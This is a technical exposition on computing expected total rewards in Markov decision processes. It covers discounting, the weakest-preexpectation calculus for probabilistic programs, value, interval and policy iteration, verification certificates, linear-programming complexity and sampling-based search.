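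The solution is unique only among bounded functions. If a process moves from stage $i$ to stage $i+1$ forever without earning anything, the equation is $v(i) = \gamma v(i+1)$. Both $v(i) = 0$ and $v(i) = \gamma^{-i}$ solve it, but the second grows without limit. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the discounted equations $v = \max(\gamma v, 1)$ and $v = \min(\gamma v, 1)$ have the unique finite solutions 1 and 0, respectively.

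We can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after each step, whatever has happened so far, and $1-\gamma$ as the probability that it stops for good. It is then still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total weights that step's reward by $\gamma^t$. For every policy, the undiscounted expected total of the process with stopping equals the discounted expected total of the original one. Discounting turns any finite MDP into a stochastic shortest path problem in which every policy reaches the end, after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

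Discounting by $\gamma$ gives the same expected total as continuing with probability $\gamma$ after each step, but the totals can vary differently around that average. If every step earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is always 10, while the undiscounted total of the process that may stop has mean 10 and variance 90.

Discounting changes the question because the timing of a reward matters as well as its size. In the random walk, the discounted cost of returning to 0 is $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)}$. This is about 14 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 141 for $\gamma = 0.9999$, so the answer depends mostly on the discount factor.

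LATER-IS-BETTER, where stopping at stage $i$ earns $i/(i+1)$, had no optimal policy without discounting, but it has one with discounting. Continuing from stage $i$ is better than stopping there as long as $(i+1)^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is best to stop at stage 3, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is equally good to stop at stage 9 or 10.

Discounting can change the result drastically when we minimise costs. In COUNTDOWN, one picks a number $n$, waits $n$ steps and incurs a cost of 1, so the minimal cost is 1. With discounting, the cost shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, so the infimum is 0 for every $\gamma$ below 1. The University of Alberta notes state that the discounted objective may not faithfully capture a decision problem, but use it at first because its mathematics is simple.

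## Probabilistic programs and their execution trees

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also toss coins. Such programs describe MDPs compactly, since a few lines of text can stand for infinitely many states. The possible runs of a program form a tree of histories, and we can derive equations from its text whose least solutions we want. If the tree and the least solutions give the same expected reward, we can prove facts about that reward without exploring the tree.

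### A small language

Batz and colleagues use the probabilistic guarded command language, or pGCL. Its variables hold non-negative rational numbers, and it has eight commands:

- `skip` does nothing.
- `x := A` gives the variable x the value of the expression A.
- `reward(r)` collects the reward r, which may be infinite.
- `C1; C2` runs C1 and then C2.
- `{C1} [p] {C2}` tosses a coin and runs C1 with probability p, otherwise C2.
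- `{C1} □ {C2}` leaves the choice between C1 and C2 to a policy.
- `if (B) {C1} else {C2}` runs C1 if the condition B holds, otherwise C2.
- `while (B) {C}` repeats C as long as B holds.

RETRY takes a few lines. The variable `done` is 0 while the job is unfinished and 1 afterwards.

```
done := 0;
while (done = 0) {
  { reward(3); done := 1 }
  □
  { reward(1); { done := 1 } [1/2] { skip } }
}
```

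The first branch pays and the second tries. If we replace □ with [1/3], the program no longer contains a choice, and it describes the randomised policy that pays with probability 1/3 on each visit.

### Running a program forwards

At any moment, two things determine how a program can continue: the text it still has to run and the values of its variables. Batz and colleagues call such a pair a configuration. Write LOOP for the whole `while` loop of RETRY, BODY for the choice inside it and FLIP for the coin toss. Starting from LOOP with `done` at 0, a failed try takes five steps:

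1. The loop's condition holds, so the remaining program becomes BODY; LOOP.
2. The policy picks the second branch, which leaves `reward(1)`; FLIP; LOOP.
3. The program collects 1, which leaves FLIP; LOOP.
4. The coin lands tails, which leaves `skip`; LOOP.
5. The `skip` does nothing, which leaves LOOP with `done` still at 0.

After a success or a payment, `done` is 1, so the condition fails and the program ends. The process then moves to an extra state ⊥ and stays there without earning anything, so a run collects any reward for the final values of the variables only once.

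The configurations and steps form the operational MDP. Only □ offers two actions, and only a coin toss has two possible next configurations, so branching is finite. There are countably many programs and combinations of values, so the default conventions hold. A single MDP contains every program in the language, and picking a program means picking a starting state.

Step 1 unfolds the loop by one pass, and only when the process reaches it. RETRY reaches eleven configurations, because a failed try leads back to one it has already visited. Its execution tree is still infinite. The tree is like the one we drew earlier, except that a try now takes several steps, and the expected totals are the same.

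Programs with unbounded variables usually reach infinitely many configurations. SKIP-OR-TOSS is an example, with a variable y for the position and a fee r:

```
while (x = 0) {
  { reward(r) } □ { { x := 1 } [1/2] { skip } };
  y := y + 1
}
```

If the coin lands heads at position i, the program ends with y equal to i + 1, which is the amount due, so we can count the final value of y as a reward and leave out a separate payment command. The language of PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, requires every variable to be bounded, which keeps models finite. Without such bounds, a model can have infinitely many states, and no software can visit them all one by one.

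### Reasoning backwards

The alternative is to work backwards through the program text. A postexpectation X assigns a number from 0 to infinity to every combination of final values. The weakest preexpectation of a program C, written $\mathrm{wp}[C](X)$, is a function of the initial values. It is meant to be the maximum or minimum expected sum of the rewards that C collects and the final value of X. The maximising and minimising versions differ only in the rule for □.

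| Command | Value before the command |
|---|---|
| `skip` | X |
| `x := A` | X with A in place of x |
| `reward(r)` | r + X |
| `C1; C2` | wp[C1](wp[C2](X)) |
| `{C1} [p] {C2}` | p · wp[C1](X) + (1 − p) · wp[C2](X) |
| `{C1} □ {C2}` | the smaller, or the larger, of wp[C1](X) and wp[C2](X) |
| `if (B) {C1} else {C2}` | wp[C1](X) where B holds, wp[C2](X) elsewhere |
| `while (B) {C}` | the least Y that equals wp[C](Y) where B holds and X elsewhere |

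Suppose a program either adds 1 to x or doubles it, each with probability 1/2, and we want the expected final value of x. The postexpectation is x. Applying the two assignments to it gives x + 1 and 2x, which average to 1.5x + 0.5. If x starts at 4, the final value is 5 or 8, and the average is 6.5.

The loop rule holds because `while (B) {C}` is equivalent to testing B once and, if B holds, running C and then the same loop again. The loop's value therefore satisfies an equation in which it appears on both sides, as in the Bellman equation.

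For RETRY, we count nothing at the end, so X is 0. Let a be the value of the loop when `done` is 0. The loop rule sets its value to 0 when `done` is 1. In the first branch, the assignment leads to the value 0 and the reward adds 3, which gives 3. In the second branch, heads leads to 0 and tails to a. The average is a/2 and the reward adds 1, so the branch is worth 1 + a/2. The two versions of the loop rule are

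$$a = \min\{3,\ 1 + \tfrac12 a\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \max\{3,\ 1 + \tfrac12 a\}.$$

These are the Bellman equations we solved earlier, and their least solutions are 2 and 3. Here the loop rule gives a finished job the value 0. The program starts with `done := 0`, so its value is that of an unfinished job, which is 2 or 3.

For SKIP-OR-TOSS with a positive fee and postexpectation y, the same procedure gives a minimum of y + 2 for the infinitely many states where x is 0.

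Batz and colleagues call the minimising version demonic and the maximising version angelic, but these names are the wrong way round for a cost such as RETRY's.

### Why the two agree

Batz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that the calculus is sound. For every program, every postexpectation X and all initial values, the minimising weakest preexpectation equals the minimal expected reward in the operational MDP, where a run that terminates also collects X. The maximising version equals the maximal expected reward. Policies in the MDP may use the whole history, whereas the calculus resolves each nondeterministic choice where it occurs in the program.

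The first half shows that the MDP's value is at most the value given by the calculus. We assign each configuration the weakest preexpectation of its remaining program, evaluated at its current variables. For RETRY, this gives the following numbers.

| Remaining program | `done` | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| `done := 0`; LOOP | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| LOOP | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| BODY; LOOP | 0 | 2 | 3 |
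| `reward(3)`; `done := 1`; LOOP | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| `reward(1)`; FLIP; LOOP | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| FLIP; LOOP | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| `skip`; LOOP | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| `done := 1`; LOOP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOOP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| none (just ended) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ⊥ | | 0 | 0 |

Each number equals the reward of its configuration plus the best or average value of the next configurations. For example, FLIP; LOOP leads with equal chances to configurations with minimum 0 and 2, and its own minimum is their average, 1. Batz and colleagues prove by induction on the structure of the program that this equality always holds, so the numbers solve the Bellman equation of the operational MDP. By Park induction, the least solution of that equation can't exceed these numbers, and by the theorem for infinite rewards, it is the minimal expected reward.

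The second half shows that the calculus's value is at most the MDP's value, again by induction on the structure of the program. The induction uses one fact about sequences. Suppose we run C1 and, when it ends, collect the minimal expected reward of C2 from the state reached. The minimal expected total is at most the minimal expected reward of `C1; C2`, because any policy for the sequence consists of a policy for C1 and, for each way C1 can end, a policy for C2 whose expected reward is at least the minimum for C2 from that state.

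The interesting case is a loop `while (B) {C}`. Let m be its minimal expected reward in the MDP, as a function of the variables, and let F be the map in the loop rule, which sends Y to wp[C](Y) where B holds and to X elsewhere. By Park induction, F(m) ≤ m is enough to show that wp[`while (B) {C}`](X) ≤ m.

1. Where B fails, the loop ends at once, so both sides equal X.
2. Where B holds, F(m) is wp[C](m). By the induction hypothesis for C, this is at most the minimal expected reward of running C once and then collecting m.
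3. By the fact about sequences, that is at most the minimal expected reward of running C and then the loop.
4. Unfolding the loop earns nothing, so this last value is m.

The first half uses only that a loop's value solves its equation, but the second half also needs it to be the least solution. If the calculus used a larger solution, it would still give an upper bound, but not the exact value. For `while (true) {skip}`, the equation is Y = Y, which every function solves. The program runs forever and collects no reward, so only the least solution, 0, is correct. With `reward(1)` in place of `skip`, the equation is Y = 1 + Y, and its only solution is infinity.

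### Why infinite rewards are unavoidable

Some programs have infinite expected totals, such as the random walk that always returns to 0. The rule for sequences also requires allowing single rewards to be infinite.

Suppose a program sets x to 0 or 1 by a coin toss and then, if x is 1, takes that random walk with a reward of 1 per step. Every command has a finite reward. But to find the value of the coin toss, the calculus uses the value of the rest of the program as the postexpectation, which is 0 if x is 0 and infinite if x is 1. One final state in the MDP for the coin toss alone therefore has an infinite reward. Because the induction treats the parts of a program separately, it needs a theorem that covers such MDPs, even when every reward in the program is finite.

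### From Kozen to the general theorem

According to Batz and colleagues, in the 1980s Dexter Kozen proposed the first logic for the expected values of probabilistic programs with unbounded loops. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan added free choice and coined the name "weakest preexpectation", after Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the initial state that guarantees a given condition at the end. If X is 1 where some condition holds and 0 elsewhere, the weakest preexpectation is the lowest or highest probability that the program ends with that condition true.

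These calculi value only the final state. Later ones also add up running time along the way, and the reward command generalises this.

In 2014, Friedrich Gretz, Joost-Pieter Katoen and McIver proved that the calculus agrees with an operational MDP. Their theorem covers only reward-free programs with bounded postexpectations, so it doesn't apply to SKIP-OR-TOSS, where the final value of y is unbounded. Batz and colleagues remove both restrictions. Their proof closely follows two earlier ones, for programs with pointers and for amortised running times. The theorem on least fixed points replaces the special arguments that each new calculus used to need.

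### Several totals at once

Verscht and colleagues extend the calculus to several quantities at once, such as the robot's chance of success and its time left. Their version computes the set of all combinations that policies can achieve or approach, together with everything below them. At a free choice, it takes the sets of both branches and all mixtures between them. At a coin toss, it takes weighted averages of one point from each set. A loop is again a least fixed point, with sets ordered by inclusion.

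Their casino example has infinitely many useful plans. In each round, a player either cashes out or gambles. A gamble adds 1 to the winnings with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends the game, leaving the player with nothing. The player wants both to play many rounds and to win a lot.

| Gambles to win before cashing out | Expected rounds | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
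| 2 | 2.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.79 |
| never cash out | 3 | 0 |

Aiming for two wins and aiming for three both bring in exactly 8/9 on average, but aiming for three lasts longer. Each win added to the target beyond three lowers the average winnings and adds rounds, so no plan that aims for three or more wins is better than another in both winnings and length.

To prove that the calculus finds exactly this set, Verscht and colleagues need an upper and a lower bound. Park induction carries over and gives the upper bound. A guess is a valid lower bound if one pass through the loop doesn't lower it and either the loop always ends within some fixed number of passes from the given start, or it ends with probability 1 under every policy and all the quantities are bounded. The casino meets neither of these last two conditions, because a lucky player can go on for any number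 of rounds and the winnings have no limit. They instead use a sequence of guesses, one for each number of passes, and show that each follows from the one before.

They prove that the calculus agrees with the operational MDP for any number of quantities. A memoryless policy depends only on the configuration, meaning the place in the program and the values of the variables, so we can write it into the program as conditions on its choices. "Always try" is RETRY with the condition for paying set to false. "Try once, then pay" would need an extra variable to record the first try. Memoryless policies approach every achievable combination, so programs with such conditions do too. For a single quantity, the maximising calculus therefore gives the supremum over these programs. Earlier results needed policies with memory.

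Writing the Lean version of their proofs, with help from a language model, uncovered subtle edge cases. For the robot, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 proposed the loop invariant, and Lean confirmed it. This division of labour suits the method because finding an invariant takes ingenuity, while checking one is routine.

### Other questions about a single total

Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, change the program and keep the ordinary calculus. One of their programs is a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds, which is RETRY under "always try". A second version adds 0.5 to the total for setting up a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. Both have an expected total of 2, but the variance is 2 without the cache and 0.75 with it.

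To find the variance, we need the expected square of the total cost. We can count the cost in a variable t and use t² as the postexpectation. This works if the program ends with probability 1, which no algorithm can decide in general. For a loop that runs forever and costs 1 per pass, this method gives 0 instead of infinity, because t² is evaluated only when the program ends.

Schröer and Katoen's new program collects the square of the total reward gradually. When a reward of 1 raises the total from t to t + 1, the program collects 2t + 1, the increase in the square. Under "always try", the tries contribute 1, 3, 5 and so on, with probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The expected square is therefore 6, and the variance is 6 − 2² = 2.

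The same transformation works for any nondecreasing function of the total. For the chance of a total of 4 or more, the function jumps from 0 to 1 at 4, so only the fourth try earns a reward, and that try happens with probability 1/8. Such questions require the state to include the total so far, which the variable t records.

Discounting can also be handled by changing the program, adding a variable that counts the rewards so far and is used to shrink each new one. With a factor of 0.9, "always try" has an expected discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82. Schröer and Katoen's language has no free choice, so it handles one policy at a time, but this lets them use an existing verifier, Caesar, without modification.

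### How large the formulas get

Working backwards avoids building the tree, but the formulas can grow as fast as the tree. In *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that goes through a list of numbers. For each positive number, it tosses a fair coin and sets x to 0 on heads. If k of the numbers are positive, the expected final value of x is its initial value divided by $2^k$.

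Existing tools write this as one case for every combination of positive and non-positive numbers, so they produce $2^N$ cases for only N + 1 different values. Basgöze and colleagues store the formula as a diagram in which cases with the same continuation share a node, much as dynamic programming merges repeated nodes of the execution tree. For this program, the diagram grows with the square of N. A solver also removes branches whose conditions contradict each other, which in one example with 40 loop passes cuts the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. They used these diagrams to verify a network protocol for 25 participants, compared with 5 for earlier tools.

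## Computing the value

Each definition of the value leads to its own algorithms. Averaging over runs lets us evaluate one policy, which we can then improve. The execution tree leads to search from the current state, and the least solution leads to iteration and linear programming. Unless we say otherwise, the MDPs here have finitely many states and finite, non-negative rewards.

### When to stop iterating

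Iteration from zero, usually called value iteration, gives a lower bound after every step. The obvious rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small amount in a single step.

In a process we call SLOW-EXIT, every step earns 1 and then ends the process with probability 1/1000. The value satisfies $v = 1 + 0.999\,v$, so it is 1000. After $n$ steps the iteration has reached $1000(1 - 0.999^n)$. Step $n$ adds $0.999^{n-1}$, and the remaining error is 999 times that amount. If we stop when a step adds less than 0.001, we stop at step 6,906 with a value of 999.002, an error of about 1.

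The rule can fail much more badly. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin until 20 heads come up in a row, and then earns 1. Each tails sends the player back to the beginning. The player is certain to succeed eventually, so the value is 1 in every state before the end. For $k$ up to 20, step $k$ of the iteration changes only the state that is $k$ heads away from success, raising its value from 0 to $2^{-k}$. At step 10 this change is below 0.001, so the iteration stops while the starting state still has the value 0. Raising that value to 1/2 would take about 1.45 million steps, and each additional head required doubles that number.

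### Approaching from both sides

Interval iteration runs a second sequence downwards from an upper bound and stops when the two sequences are close enough. If we start SLOW-EXIT at 0 and 2000, the gap after $n$ steps is $2000 \cdot 0.999^n$, which falls below 0.001 after 14,502 steps. The upper sequence can start at 1 for probabilities, but for expected rewards we must first compute a bound, such as the $RN/p$ we derived for stochastic shortest paths.

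The upper sequence can get stuck if the equation has several solutions. Suppose stopping in WAIT-OR-STOP earns 1 only half the time. The maximum equation is then $v = \max(v, \tfrac12)$, and the upper sequence stays at 1 while the lower one stays at 1/2. The remedy is to find the end components, which are sets of states where some policy can stay forever and can move between any two of them. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how interval iteration for probabilities first collapses each end component into a single state. Here that removes the action *wait* and leaves 1/2 as the only solution.

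The method in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) needs no upper bound to start with. Take a process without choices. Let $x_k(s)$ be the expected reward over the first $k$ steps from $s$, and $y_k(s)$ the probability that the process is still running after them. If $u$ is the highest value of any state, then

$$V(s) \le x_k(s) + y_k(s)\,u.$$

In the state where the value is $u$, this gives $u \le x_k/(1-y_k)$. So the largest ratio $x_k(s)/(1-y_k(s))$ over all running states is an upper bound on every value, and by the same argument the smallest ratio is a lower bound. In SLOW-EXIT the ratio after one step is 1/0.001 = 1000, which is already the exact value. With the 20 heads, all the ratios are 1 after 20 steps. These cases are easy because every run ends in the same way. In general the bounds gradually get closer together, and if there are choices, the best action may depend on values we don't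 know yet.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) guesses the upper bound. It runs ordinary iteration until the values seem to have settled, adds a little to each, and checks the result by Park induction. In SLOW-EXIT we could add 2 to 999.002. One application of the operator turns 1001.002 into 1001.001, which is lower, so 1001.002 is a proven upper bound. If we had added only 0.5, the value would have risen, and we would have had to iterate further.

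The paper tests this on the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a shared collection of models. Plain value iteration was fast but occasionally wrong. On many of the models where the optimistic version took much longer, the plain version returned an incorrect result, so the extra time was often needed to get a correct one.

### Certificates

Even a sound algorithm can give a wrong answer if its implementation has a bug. Chatterjee and colleagues also list unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party libraries as sources of error. They propose having the algorithm produce a certificate, a small amount of extra output that a separate program can use to check the result. They proved in Isabelle that their certificates are sound and generated a verified checker.

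A certificate for an upper bound on a maximal probability or a maximal total reward needs only one value per state, chosen so that the values together pass the test of Park induction. A lower bound needs more, because the same test with the inequality reversed can accept values that are too high. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the reversed test accepts 1/2 as a lower bound on the minimal probability of stopping, although that probability is 0.

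Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a number $r(s)$ to each state. At the target, $r$ must be at least 0. At every other state, for every action, it must be at least 1 more than the smallest $r$ among the possible next states. If $r(s)$ is finite, every policy has a positive probability of reaching the target from $s$, and the certificate may give a positive probability only to states where $r$ is finite. In WAIT-OR-STOP, waiting in *open* leads back to *open*, so $r(\textit{open})$ must be at least 1 more than itself. Only an infinite value satisfies this, so the checker rejects the guess of 1/2.

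Rounding is a difficulty here because the checker uses exact fractions, while most tools compute with floating-point numbers. A value that is wrong in its last digit can fail the test. One solution is to round down when iterating from below and up when iterating from above. Another is to replace the operator $\Phi$ by a mixture

$$\gamma v + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(v),$$

which has the same fixed points but makes the sequences rise or fall strictly in the long run. Both can slow the iteration down. Chatterjee and colleagues built the certificates into Storm, a widely used model checker, and found bugs in their own code while doing so. They also carried out the first formal certification of the benchmark set's reference results.

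### Improving one policy at a time

Policy iteration, which goes back to Howard, computes the exact value of one policy by solving linear equations. In each state, it then switches to a better action if looking one step ahead finds one, and it repeats both steps until no switch helps. To find the minimum expected cost of RETRY, we might start with the policy "pay at once", which costs 3. Trying once and then following that policy costs $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, so we switch to *try*. The new policy costs 2, and paying would still cost 3, so we stop.

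This method can also stop too early. In WAIT-OR-STOP, the policy that stops has value 1. Waiting once and then stopping also has value 1, so the method keeps the stopping policy even though the minimum is 0. We must first find the states whose minimum is 0, which we will also need for linear programming.

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, policy iteration with exact arithmetic is in practice the most efficient way to compute exact values. They also say that methods based on value iteration are often faster than policy iteration, though by less than people used to believe.

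The newest broad comparison is *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (March 2026), in which Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues ran floating-point and exact versions of all the main algorithms on three benchmark sets, using two model checkers. They conclude that value iteration, including optimistic value iteration, is a sensible default and that other algorithms are better in specific settings. They reach this conclusion even though value iteration and policy iteration, unlike linear programming, can take exponential time in the worst case.

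### Linear programs

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The maximal expected reward fits this form because the least solution is the smallest $v$ with $\Phi_{\max}(v) \le v$. Being at least as large as a maximum means being at least as large as each of its terms, so we get one inequality for every action:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s v(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \ \text{ for all } s, a, \qquad v \ge 0.$$

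In RETRY the inequalities for *start* are $v(\textit{start}) \ge 3 + v(\textit{done})$ and $v(\textit{start}) \ge 1 + \tfrac12 v(\textit{done}) + \tfrac12 v(\textit{start})$. The solution is 3 for *start* and 0 for *done*. If the maximum expected reward is infinite in some state, no finite $v$ satisfies the inequalities, so we must remove such states first.

Maximising the sum of the values subject to $v(s) \le r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v(s')$ does not always give the minimal expected reward, because it finds the greatest solution. In WAIT-OR-STOP the inequalities are $v \le v$ for waiting and $v \le 1$ for stopping, so the program returns 1 instead of 0.

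To correct this, we set the value to 0 in every state where some policy never earns anything. To find these states, we start with all states and repeatedly delete any state in which every action either earns something or may lead to a deleted state, until nothing changes. In WAIT-OR-STOP we delete nothing, because waiting earns nothing and stays in *open*. In RETRY we delete *start* immediately, and the program then correctly gives it the value 2.

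After this step, the reversed program is correct if every minimum is finite. An optimal memoryless policy with a finite total can't keep collecting reward forever, so with probability 1 it reaches the states with value 0. The expected total reward up to then equals the minimum and is an upper bound on $v$.

Every linear program has a dual, another linear program with the same optimal value. For MDPs, each variable of the dual is the expected number of times a policy uses a particular action. For the minimum of RETRY, let $T$ be the expected number of tries and $Q$ the expected number of payments. The dual is to minimise $T + 3Q$ subject to $T + Q = 1 + \tfrac12 T$, which equates the expected number of decisions in *start* with the expected number of visits to it. This constraint simplifies to $T/2 + Q = 1$, the equation we used to find the range from 2 to 3.

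### How the work grows

Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this bound is only weakly polynomial, because the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on the number of operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

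For discounted MDPs, Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, gives the bound that he proved around 2010. With $m$ states, $n$ actions in total and discount factor $\gamma$, policy iteration needs at most

$$\frac{m(n-m)}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{m^2}{1-\gamma}$$

rounds. The proof shows that after every $\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{m^2}{1-\gamma}$ rounds, at least one more non-optimal action has disappeared from all later policies. There are at most $n-m$ such actions to eliminate. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick later lowered the bound to $\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{m}{1-\gamma}$.

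These bounds are strongly polynomial only if the discount factor is fixed. With 100 states, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the second bound about 167 times as large. Zhong and Ye (2026) report in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds when the discount is part of the input, even if no transition is random. For such deterministic MDPs, the simplex method, which changes one action at a time, is strongly polynomial for every discount. In *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) lower the total running time for exact solutions by reducing the problem to evaluating policies and finding approximate values.

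In a robust MDP the transition probabilities are uncertain, and we want the policy with the best worst-case value. If trying in RETRY succeeded with a probability known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, "always try" would guarantee an expected cost of at most 2.5. If the lower limit were below 1/3, paying at once would give the better guarantee. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed discount, policy iteration is also strongly polynomial when each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a given amount. In October 2026 Zhong and Ye extended this result to other kinds of uncertainty and expressed the problem as one linear program of polynomial size.

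On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming, found by AI. With it we can compute the minimal and maximal expected total reward of a finite MDP in strongly polynomial time, without discounting. The linear programs for the minimum and the maximum have one variable per state and one inequality per action. Before using them we have to find the states with infinite or zero values, but for that we only need to know which transitions are possible and which rewards are zero. Discounted MDPs can also be solved in strongly polynomial time when $\gamma$ is part of the input, which Ye had listed as an open question in 2023. The algorithm also solves Zhong and Ye's linear program, so their whole class of robust MDPs can be solved in strongly polynomial time for a fixed discount.

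OpenAI's release of the same day disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. Huiberts concludes that the simplex method can't be polynomial in general if it only moves from corner to corner along edges. This obstacle doesn't arise in discounted MDPs, because the corners of the dual program are the deterministic memoryless policies, and neighbouring corners differ only in the action chosen in one state. We can therefore get from any corner to any other in at most $m$ moves, although a particular rule for choosing moves may take much longer.

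*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a new polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see everything that has happened.

Fixing the number of steps can make an MDP harder to solve. According to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), computing an optimal policy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The number of steps can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it, and the best action may change from step to step.

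### Sampling the tree

All these methods store a number for every state, which is impossible for a game like Pac-Man. Searching the execution tree from the current state avoids this storage, but the tree may be too wide to search in full, because an action can have millions of possible next states.

The sparse sampling algorithm of Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng (2002) needs only a simulator that draws a random next state for any state and action. From the current state, we draw $C$ next states for each action, then repeat this from each of those states, down to depth $H$. We then roll back this smaller tree, using the average of the $C$ samples in place of the true average.

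With $A$ actions per state, this takes about $(AC)^H$ calls to the simulator, regardless of the number of states. The number of samples we need to estimate an average depends on the range of the values and the accuracy we want, not on the number of possible outcomes. If each average is off by at most $\lambda$, the total error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, plus the error from cutting the tree, because discounting shrinks the errors from deeper levels.

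The estimates tend to be too high because taking the maximum over noisy averages picks out those that are high by chance. For example, if two actions each earn 1 with probability 1/2, the true value is 1/2.

| Samples per action | Average estimate of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.588 |
| 100 | 0.528 |

With one sample per action, the estimate equals the advance value we found when each action had its own coin. Drawing more samples removes the advantage of hindsight.

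The number of calls grows exponentially with depth. Suppose there are two actions, we draw ten samples for each, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and we allow an error of 0.1 from cutting off the tree, a depth of 5 is enough and we need 3.2 million calls. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and we allow an error of 0.01, we need a depth of 66 steps, the effective horizon, and about $10^{86}$ calls.

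Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that any method that relies only on a simulator needs, in the worst case, a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, a tree of depth $H$ may have two actions at each node, no randomness, and a reward at just one of the $2^H$ leaves. Trying a leaf without the reward rules out only that leaf, so a method may have to try almost all of them.

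Later methods sample some actions more than others. UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, favors actions that have done well so far or have seldom been tried. It became the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes the Pac-Man program. It works well in many games, but Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that on some trees it can be far slower than trying every leaf. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues obtained a polynomial bound in 2019 by adding a bonus to the objective for choosing actions at random, which replaces the maximum at each node with a smooth function. For a fixed discount, the number of samples then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

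### Iterating with estimated probabilities

When we don't know the probabilities in the Bellman operator, we can also estimate the operator from samples, apply it, and improve the estimate as more data comes in. With a discount, the effect of early errors shrinks over time, but without one it may be permanent. For example, if an early error sets the value in WAIT-OR-STOP to 5, the maximum keeps it there even after the estimates become accurate.

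Baldan, Gurke and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Fixpoints of Learned Functions*, solve this by shrinking the values slightly at every step:

$$v_{n+1} = (1-\beta_n)\big(v_n + \alpha_n(\Phi_n(v_n) - v_n)\big).$$

Here $\Phi_n$ is the current estimate of the operator, $\alpha_n$ sets how far to move towards the new value, and $\beta_n$ sets how much to shrink it. The $\beta_n$ must tend to 0, but their sum must be infinite so that the remaining shrinking can always undo an earlier overestimate.

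With $\alpha_n = 1$ and $\beta_n = 1/(n+1)$, the value of WAIT-OR-STOP falls from 5 to 2.5, 1.67, 1.25, 1 and 0.83. The reward for stopping then raises it to 0.857 and 0.875, and it tends to the correct maximum of 1. Baldan and colleagues prove that such schemes converge to the least solution for MDPs and turn-based stochastic games, even with estimates from samples. The schemes may also update only some of the states at each step, which is necessary when there are too many to update at once.
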